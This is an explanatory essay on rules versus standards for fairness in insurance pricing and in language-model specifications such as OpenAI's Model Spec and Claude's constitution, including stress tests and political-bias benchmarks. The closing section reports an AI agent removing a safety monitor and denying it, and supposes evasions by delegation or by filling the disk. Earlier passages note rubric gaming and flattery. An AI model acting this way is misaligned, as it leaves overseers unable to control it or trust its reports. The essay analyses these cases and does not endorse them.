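Wachter and colleagues themselves criticise a test that some courts have used implicitly, which is whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees are exactly half of those harmed, so the company passes. The test gives less protection to smaller minorities. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023),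 moral assumptions often remain implicit in judicial reasoning as well as in fairness metrics.

A longer rule could list many of the circumstances that judges consider, but whoever wrote it would have to foresee them. A 2019 list of misfortunes that excuse a poor credit score would probably have included divorce and serious illness, but probably not a government order to close one's restaurant because of a pandemic. An unforeseen circumstance can make a price unfair even though it passes every test on the list, which is a problem for tests meant to guarantee fairness. It can also excuse a price that fails a test, which is a problem for tests that every fair price is supposed to pass.

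Wachter and colleagues respond with a measure that judges can use as evidence while still deciding the case themselves. Among people who are alike in some relevant way, it compares a protected group's share of those who did badly with its share of those who did well. In admissions data from six departments at the University of California, Berkeley, women were 46 percent of rejected applicants but only 32 percent of those admitted. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After adjusting for department, women were 40 percent of those rejected and 42 percent of those admitted.

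By this measure, at the unaware prices in the example with groups A and B, A makes up 80 percent of the people who pay more than average and 20 percent of those who pay less. People who live in the same place all pay the same price, so the disparity disappears when they are compared only with each other. The insurer's prices therefore look highly unequal or perfectly equal depending on whether a court accepts place as a relevant similarity between customers. The measure would give the same results at the discrimination-free prices, because it records who pays more than average but not how much more, so a court would need other evidence to detect the proxy effect.

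### Optimising against a fixed test

People who know exactly how an official will judge them can aim to meet the criteria rather than serve their purpose. After the United States began to penalise hospitals that readmitted too many patients within 30 days, some hospitals stayed below the threshold by recording readmissions under a different code. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* notes that this also corrupts the data used to train later models.

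A company can pass a fairness test by changing how it reports its decisions, without changing the decisions themselves. Suppose a company rejects 60 women and 40 men, and a regulator objects whenever a protected group makes up more than half of those rejected. The company could report the women as three groups, with 30 white, 15 Black and 15 Asian women, so that no group is a majority. Wachter and colleagues call this tactic "divide and conquer". If the law does not specify a metric, a company can also choose whichever one makes its system look best.

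The damage depends on whether the regulator treats passing the test as proof of fairness. If it does, a company that passes by relabelling its customers is judged fair. If the test is only a minimum requirement, a company that changes its prices just enough to pass has at least met that requirement, and the regulator can still object on other grounds.

Vague requirements can also lead firms to behave strategically. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analyse a regulator that watches how firms behave before deciding exactly what to require of them. A large firm then has an incentive to act in ways that influence the decision. For example, an insurer that could cheaply build a fairer model might avoid doing so, hoping the regulator would conclude that such models were expensive. The firm loses this incentive if the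 regulator fixes the rule in advance.

### When an exact rule beats a vague one

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 100 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "do not drive unreasonably fast". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing, with officials deciding what a rule requires before people act and what a standard requires afterwards. A rule usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, but less effort to apply, because drivers, lawyers and judges don't have to work it out each time.

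Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs 2 million to write and 1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 100,000 to write and 20,000 to apply. The totals are equal at 100 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Motor insurers make millions of similar pricing decisions, which favours rules. A dispute over how to insure a new kind of vehicle may arise only a few times, so a standard could be the better choice. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what a rule requires.

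Kaplow treats complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards, since a rule can have many exceptions and a standard can be very simple. People who complain that exact constraints are crude are therefore often objecting to short ones. A regulator that bans a credit surcharge after a bereavement could extend the ban to divorce and illness and still have a rule. Adding exceptions costs money and makes the rule harder to follow, and it cannot cover events that nobody foresaw.

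Exact rules are also easier to object to. Because Colorado's draft test stated its calculation, the American Academy of Actuaries could show that the test might fail an insurer over a trivial change in a coefficient. Nobody could have made that objection to the statute's phrase "reasonable correlation". Vague wording can help legislators agree on a bill, but it postpones the argument until a regulator or court has to interpret the phrase, when fewer people may be paying attention.

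A common rule can also treat people more equally. Wachter and colleagues note that statistical evidence is often too expensive for individuals to produce and that national courts apply different standards. If every company had to report the same measure, a claimant without money for experts would start with the same figures as the company. Applying the same rule to every company also prevents one from getting a more lenient test by hiring better lawyers, although a bad rule is still bad when applied equally.

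The strongest reason for constraints in automated pricing is that an insurer has to give its software a numerical limit to find a model with an acceptable disparity, while a judge can call a disparity "considerable" without setting one. If the law doesn't provide the limit, the insurer's staff will choose it. Wachter and colleagues, who defend judicial discretion, worry about this because nobody elected the developers. They want courts to set the limit case by case, but courts hear only a few cases. Until a court rules, a provisional limit that a regulator publishes and people can challenge is better than one a company chooses privately.

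None of this tells a regulator which conception of fairness to enforce. An exact rule can enforce the wrong conception very efficiently.

### Protected groups and personalised prices

A test that compares groups needs a list of groups. Barry and Charpentier (2023), in *Melting contestation*, argue that fairness metrics take this list for granted, although groups have often gained protection only through public debate and legal action. American insurers priced by sex for decades before feminist campaigners made it a political issue. An auditor who checked only the attributes protected before then would have had no reason to compare prices for men and women.

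Barry and Charpentier worry that personalised pricing could make such campaigns less likely. A printed price table with separate columns for men and women shows every woman that she and other women pay a different price because of their sex. A telematics insurer might tell one driver that she pays more because she drives at night and another that she pays more because she brakes hard. Both explanations could be correct without either driver learning that most people with her surcharge are, for example, carers or shift workers. Explaining each price individually may even encourage people to see it as a private matter.

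This prediction is plausible, but Barry and Charpentier do not measure the effect. In their earlier paper, from 2022, they found that insurers had not yet changed their pricing models much. Outsiders can also discover patterns that no single customer can see. ProPublica compared American car insurance prices by postcode in 2017 and found that average liability premiums were 10 percent higher in areas associated with minority populations. But ProPublica knew to look for differences by race because earlier campaigns had made race a recognised ground of complaint. Its method would not have revealed a disadvantage for carers unless somebody had looked for one.

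Earlier campaigns may have contributed to the problem. Fröhlich and Williamson describe how feminists objected to judging women by group averages and asked insurers to assess individual risk more closely. Insurers responded to anti-discrimination laws partly by relying more on data about individual behaviour. A woman who drives safely may benefit, but customers who pay more because of their behaviour may find it harder to recognise a common cause.

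Barry and Charpentier's argument counts against treating any fixed list of group comparisons as a sufficient test, because an insurer could pass it and still be unfair to a group that nobody has yet named. The argument is no reason to drop the comparisons already on the list. Constraints could also make unnamed groups easier to discover. A regulator could require insurers to publish quotes for several thousand invented customers with different jobs, homes and driving habits, and check that they had done so. Campaigners could then search the quotes for patterns. Barry and Charpentier (2022) say that explicit price tables let people challenge prices but do not guarantee that the prices are fair, and the same would be true of published quotes.

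## How fairness is specified for language models and how those specifications perform

A regulator can compare insurers' quotes because they are numbers, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly produce text. They mark essays, draft letters and answer tax questions, and their developers want them to do so fairly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a long document in ordinary English describing how their models should behave.

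### How a written value reaches a model

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a vast collection of writing, in which people use the word "fair" in many conflicting senses. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour their document describes. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up one OpenAI method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Constitutional AI is an earlier Anthropic technique in which a model judges possible replies against written principles. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The combined method has roughly four steps:

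1. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant part of the document, and the model reasons about how the document applies before it replies.
2. Another model, the grader, scores the reply against the document.
3. The developer trains the model on the best examples with the document removed, so that it learns to apply the principles without having them in front of it.
4. In further training, the model earns a reward whenever the grader scores its reply highly.

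Anthropic also rewards Claude for replies that fit a list of character traits, some of which concern political balance. It puts further instructions in the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic says these instructions make a substantial difference but are not foolproof.

The word "fair" is too vague for a grader to apply, so developers often write a rubric, a list of points to score. For a model that marks essays, the rubric might give a point whenever two identical essays with different students' names receive the same mark. A model that gives every essay 5 out of 5 would earn all the points, much as an insurer that charges everyone 400 passes the calibration test. The developer could add a point for agreeing with an experienced teacher, but the model would learn that teacher's idea of a fair mark, including any mistakes in it.

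Developers also use prompts to test how well a finished model follows the document. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models followed its document significantly better than its best system from May 2024, but acknowledged that changes in its policies might explain some of the improvement. Such a score can rise because the model behaves better or because the document's requirements change, just as a bank's income limit could become compliant in July 2026 without the bank changing anything.

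### The fairness clause in OpenAI's Model Spec

The "Uphold fairness" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) tells the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When the model helps people make decisions, it should apply the same standards to similar cases and not show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". In the section's example, a user asks the model to mark a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by a student called Mike, and then the same proof by a student called Maria. The model should give both students a 5, and giving Maria a 4.5 would break the rule.

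Anyone can check that part of the clause by changing the name and running the request again. This check has the same weakness as a rule that customers with identical records must get identical quotes. Suppose a user asks the model to set prices for the four kinds of customer in the example with groups A and B. The clause seems to rule out the best-estimate list, because that list charges people with the same address different prices depending on their group. But the unaware, discrimination-free and flat lists all charge people with the same address the same price. To choose among them, the model has to decide whether an address is relevant, and the clause doesn't include a test for that.

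OpenAI doesn't want the model to avoid the subject of group differences. In another example, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by ethnicity and parents' education. Refusing would be a violation, and the model should instead look up the figures and mention that factors such as access to good schools influence them.

The *Model Spec* gives each rule a level of authority. Users and the businesses that build products on the model can override lower-level rules, but not "root" rules, which include the fairness clause. One lower-level rule concerns fairness between opinions rather than people. By default, the model should approach contested questions objectively, present the strongest arguments for each position, and give each position space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A business can switch this off. In OpenAI's example,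 a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies. So a company could sell a chatbot that argues for one side of a political dispute, but could not have it mark Maria down because of her name.

If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is sensible when a user asks for something dangerous, but it would be little help to an insurer, because someone has to set a price, and if the model declines, a person or another program will.

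### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has since published a revised and reorganised edition of the document, dated 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new edition is organised around care, human agency, honesty and transparency, keeping harm to a minimum, and being faithful to what people intend. Fairness is not one of them. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The model should still approach questions objectively, but it can take a side when someone asks it to. OpenAI admits, as it did a year earlier, that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

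OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI mainly wants them to judge what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would undermine human agency. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. In the insurance example, a model following this approach could warn an insurer that its surcharge for city living partly reflects group membership, but it would leave the decision to the insurer, at least where the law allowed a choice.

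Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same fault, because nobody in the insurance dispute would defend giving identical proofs different marks. A harder example would have Maria submit a slightly worse proof after attending a school with no mathematics teacher. Even people who accept the original example would disagree about her mark.

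Publishing such a document is also arguably a matter of fairness. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Published price tables similarly let insurance customers understand and question what they are charged.

### Judgement in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on rules. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, and Anthropic trusts the model to weigh those reasons. Fairness is one of many considerations, including privacy and people's welfare, that Claude should consider when deciding whether and how to help. The document doesn't rank them or define them precisely.

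The constitution is firmer about some specific acts. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not direct it to discriminate against them illegally. Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Claude should offer balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

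Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says other training and instructions should be consistent with both its letter and its spirit. An auditor can fairly easily compare a system prompt with the letter of the constitution, but checking it against the spirit takes the same kind of judgement the constitution requires of Claude.

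Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 rewrite may have widened the gap. The gap is narrower for fairness. Applying OpenAI's rule requires judgement about what is "relevant", and Anthropic's ban on illegal discrimination relies on the legal definition, which varies. For American lenders, for example, Regulation B dropped its effects test while some state laws kept theirs.

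Kaplow's reasoning doesn't clearly favour either rules or standards for language models. It favours rules where many similar cases arise, as in motor insurance. A widely used language model handles an enormous number of requests, but many differ in ways nobody could list beforehand. Requests to mark identical homework are common enough to justify a rule, but requests for help dividing a dead parent's furniture among three siblings, one of whom nursed the parent for years, probably aren't.

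### Stress tests for contradictions and gaps

Specifications that leave room for judgement cause trouble if models then judge differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used such differences to look for faults in specifications. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, gave them to twelve leading models, and measured how much the replies differed in the values they favoured. In such a scenario, a user might ask for help setting higher prices in poorer districts where shops face less competition, and the model would have to choose between profit and fairness to customers.

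Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed strongly. The researchers traced this to principles in the documents that contradicted each other, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good reply from a poor one.

A similar exercise in Colorado could have exposed the statute's ambiguity before any insurer had to comply. If the state had given twelve actuaries the phrase "reasonable correlation" and the unaware prices, the actuaries would probably have split between the two readings of the statute.

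Disagreement is an imperfect sign of a bad specification, though. If models broke the rules in 1 percent of the scenarios where they agree, they would break them in 5 to 13 percent of those where they disagree, so most disagreements would involve no violation. Some would be harmless, because a document can reasonably permit several replies. Others might come from training that failed to teach a clear rule. The method can also miss faults. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so all twelve could apply an ambiguous sentence in the same doubtful way and show no disagreement. Because the researchers built the scenarios to force a conflict, the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

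The study also found that different companies' models consistently favoured different values, even where their training had similar aims. When a document doesn't rank the values, the model still has to answer, and its training determines which value it puts first, even though that priority may never have been written down or approved. Insurers' staff similarly have to choose a limit when a law doesn't specify one, but they can be asked why they chose it.

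*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to check the specification itself for contradictions, without waiting for models to disagree. This can catch a conflict before training begins, as the impossibility proofs can for numerical criteria, but it can't show which of the conflicting principles the developer should give up.

### Two ways to measure political even-handedness

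Fairness between political views has been measured more than most other values, partly because of political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against what it called "woke AI". OpenAI had published its own measure a month earlier. The two companies designed different tests to measure nearly the same thing.

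| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | about 500 on 100 topics |
| What changes | which political side the user asks the model to help | how strongly the question leans left or right |
| What the grader compares | the replies to the two opposite requests | each reply with a description of an objective one |
| Main result | share of pairs that get equal treatment | average bias, from 0 to 1, across five faults |

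Anthropic's test resembles changing the name Mike to Maria. If one user asks for an essay in favour of gun control and another asks for one against it, the essays should be of similar quality. Two equally poor essays would pass this test, so Anthropic also measured how often the model refused and how often it acknowledged opposing views.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the company's models at the time, treated 95 and 94 percent of pairs evenly, but they differed more on one of the extra measures. Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of replies and Sonnet in 28 percent. For even treatment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The top four scores are so close that giving more weight to acknowledging opposing views could move a company up or down the ranking.

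OpenAI's grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than the company's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual replies showed signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 200 were political, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 2 percent of the political ones.

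A model can do well on one test of fairness and badly on another. Suppose one user asks for the case that vaccines cause autism and another asks for the case that they don't. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would do well on a test of equal treatment. But under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, attention should follow evidence, so on a factual question the model should make clear that the evidence favours one side. The disagreement about insurance was similar. Giving each view equal space is like charging everyone 400, while giving each view the space its evidence deserves is like charging people their expected losses. Neither principle works for every topic, because few people want the flat-Earth view to get equal space or the most popular opinion on abortion to get nearly all of it.

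Both companies used language models as graders. Anthropic repeated its grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's graders on more than 90 percent of pairs, whereas human raters agreed only 85 percent of the time. This shows that the graders applied similar standards, but two graders trained on similar text could share a mistaken idea of balance.

The tests also depend on a predefined list of sides. Anthropic concentrated on current American politics, where opinions divide naturally into left and right. A model could pass and still treat unfairly a view that neither American party holds, or mishandle a land dispute between two villages in Kenya. Barry and Charpentier's worry about unnamed groups therefore applies to opinions too.

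### Why group criteria transfer poorly

Independence, separation and sufficiency compare scores or outcomes across groups, so they need a score, a defined population and often a later outcome. A lender's model has all of these, but a general-purpose language model does tasks as varied as drafting a wedding speech and explaining a tenancy agreement. For the speech, it isn't clear what an equal result for men and women would be. The speeches could be equally long, equally funny or equally well received, and a model could achieve one of these without the others.

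Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, review the main technical definitions of fairness and argue that each either does not logically extend to language models or is unworkable for them. The main obstacle is the number of uses, affected populations and sensitive attributes. A company that compared 10 attributes with 5 groups each across 1,000 uses would have 50,000 group results to examine, before looking at groups defined by more than one attribute, such as older women. A test that suits one use might also be wrong for another. The hospital software, for example, predicted costs accurately but chose patients badly.

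Leaving out the protected attribute is also harder with language models. An insurer can delete a column called "group", but a language model's input is text, and a loan applicant who mentions a mosque, a women's college or a grandmother's village reveals something about group membership. Deleting such details could remove relevant facts, such as that the applicant's income comes from teaching at the college, and the remaining vocabulary might still act as a proxy for group membership.

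This argument rules out certifying a language model as fair for every purpose, but not testing its fairness for one purpose, so the title of Anthis and colleagues' paper is too strong. If a bank used a language model to approve loans, an auditor could record its decisions, wait for repayments and apply all three group criteria. The impossibility proofs would also apply. Anthis and colleagues recommend pursuing fairness in particular contexts, with developers taking responsibility and affected people taking part. A developer that sells one model to a million businesses can't do this for each of them, so the bank would have to do much of the testing. The bank knows its customers but may know little about how the developer trained the model.

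### When identical treatment is a mistake

The test with Mike and Maria assumes that a model should ignore who someone is. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that this is sometimes wrong. American law makes only men liable for a military draft, so a model that gave a man and a woman the same answer about whether they could be drafted would misinform one of them. The harm of an insult can also depend on the group it targets. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one, because it repeats a stereotype.

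Wang and colleagues call the ability to make such distinctions difference awareness. They built a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with 16,000 questions in eight scenarios, and ran it on ten models. They found that difference awareness is separate from the dimensions of fairness that existing tests measure, and that methods developers use to reduce bias could make it worse. This may be because those methods teach a model to give every group the same answer, which would earn a perfect score on tests where that is correct but fail when groups deserve different answers.

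The researchers separate questions of fact from questions of value, and both from associations between a group and a trait. In pension disputes, whether women live longer than men on average is a question of fact, and a model that denied the difference would be wrong. Whether women should pay more for the same monthly pension is a question of value. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court accepted the figures and still ruled for the women. Training a model to answer factual questions more accurately would not teach it whether the Court was right, so a single score for difference awareness could mix knowledge with moral opinion.

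Earlier researchers took poor scores on these questions to mean that models fail to identify relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) offers another explanation. A model may be able to identify a difference but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. The researchers therefore had models identify the relevant differences between the groups before making a decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this two-step method did significantly better than asking for a decision straight away, even when the researchers gave a single-step method an advantage by simulating a leak of test material.

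The improvement is good evidence that the model already had much of the knowledge, since a model can't report a difference it has never learned. It is weaker evidence about why the model hadn't used that knowledge. Asking a model to look for differences also implies that some exist, which might lead it to treat people differently where it shouldn't. A fair test therefore needs many cases like Mike and Maria's, where the right answer to the first step is that there is no relevant difference.

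A rubric that rewards identical answers can train a model away from the behaviour its developers want. Under OpenAI's clause, a model should consider relevant context as well as ignore irrelevant details. Ignoring irrelevant details is much easier to test automatically, so a developer in a hurry is likely to train only for that.

### Where the insurance analogy breaks down

The insurer in the example has to collect 800,000, so a discount for one customer means a higher price for another. Many requests to a language model have no fixed total to divide. Giving Maria's proof the 5 it deserves doesn't lower Mike's score. The conflict returns when the model allocates something scarce, such as ten interviews among a hundred job applicants, because choosing one applicant leaves fewer places for the others. Much of the difficulty with fair prices comes from this scarcity, so some value words given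 to an AI system may produce conflicts that are easier to resolve.

In other respects insurance is the easier case, because premiums and claims are both sums of money. An insurer never observes a customer's risk, but with enough customers it can find out whether a class paid too much on average. If a language model gives a teenager a one-sided account of a war, there is no later claims record to measure how unfair it was. Values such as care and human agency, two of the five values OpenAI listed in 2026, are even harder to measure. A developer can ask users whether they felt cared for, but a flattering reply might score better than an honest one.

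An insurer can also calculate every price on its list before anyone buys a policy, but a developer cannot list every reply its model will give. Tests on a sample of requests can miss failures that appear only in unusual conversations or after a user has talked to the model for weeks.

Pricing software needs a number for every limit, while a language model can work with a phrase such as "considerably more women than men" and explain how it interpreted it. This could make a vague standard much cheaper to apply, in Kaplow's sense, because nobody would have to hire a lawyer for each case. The developer would still need to check that the model interpreted the phrase consistently, and people who rejected the standard itself would have no reason to be satisfied.

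In both insurance and AI, compliance with a ban on a specific act is easier to check than fairness. Constantin mentions OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Investigators can see that the monitor is gone without a theory of value. It is similarly simple for an official to check whether an insurance pricing formula uses marital status.

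But a rule that bans a specific act leaves room for substitutes. An insurer barred from using marital status can offer a discount for a second car, and an agent barred from removing a monitor could ask another agent to do it or fill the disk until the monitor stops working. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new document says the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That closes an obvious loophole but makes the rule harder to check. If an agent deletes old files to make space and the monitor needed one of them, somebody has to decide whether the agent meant to get around the ban or did it by accident.
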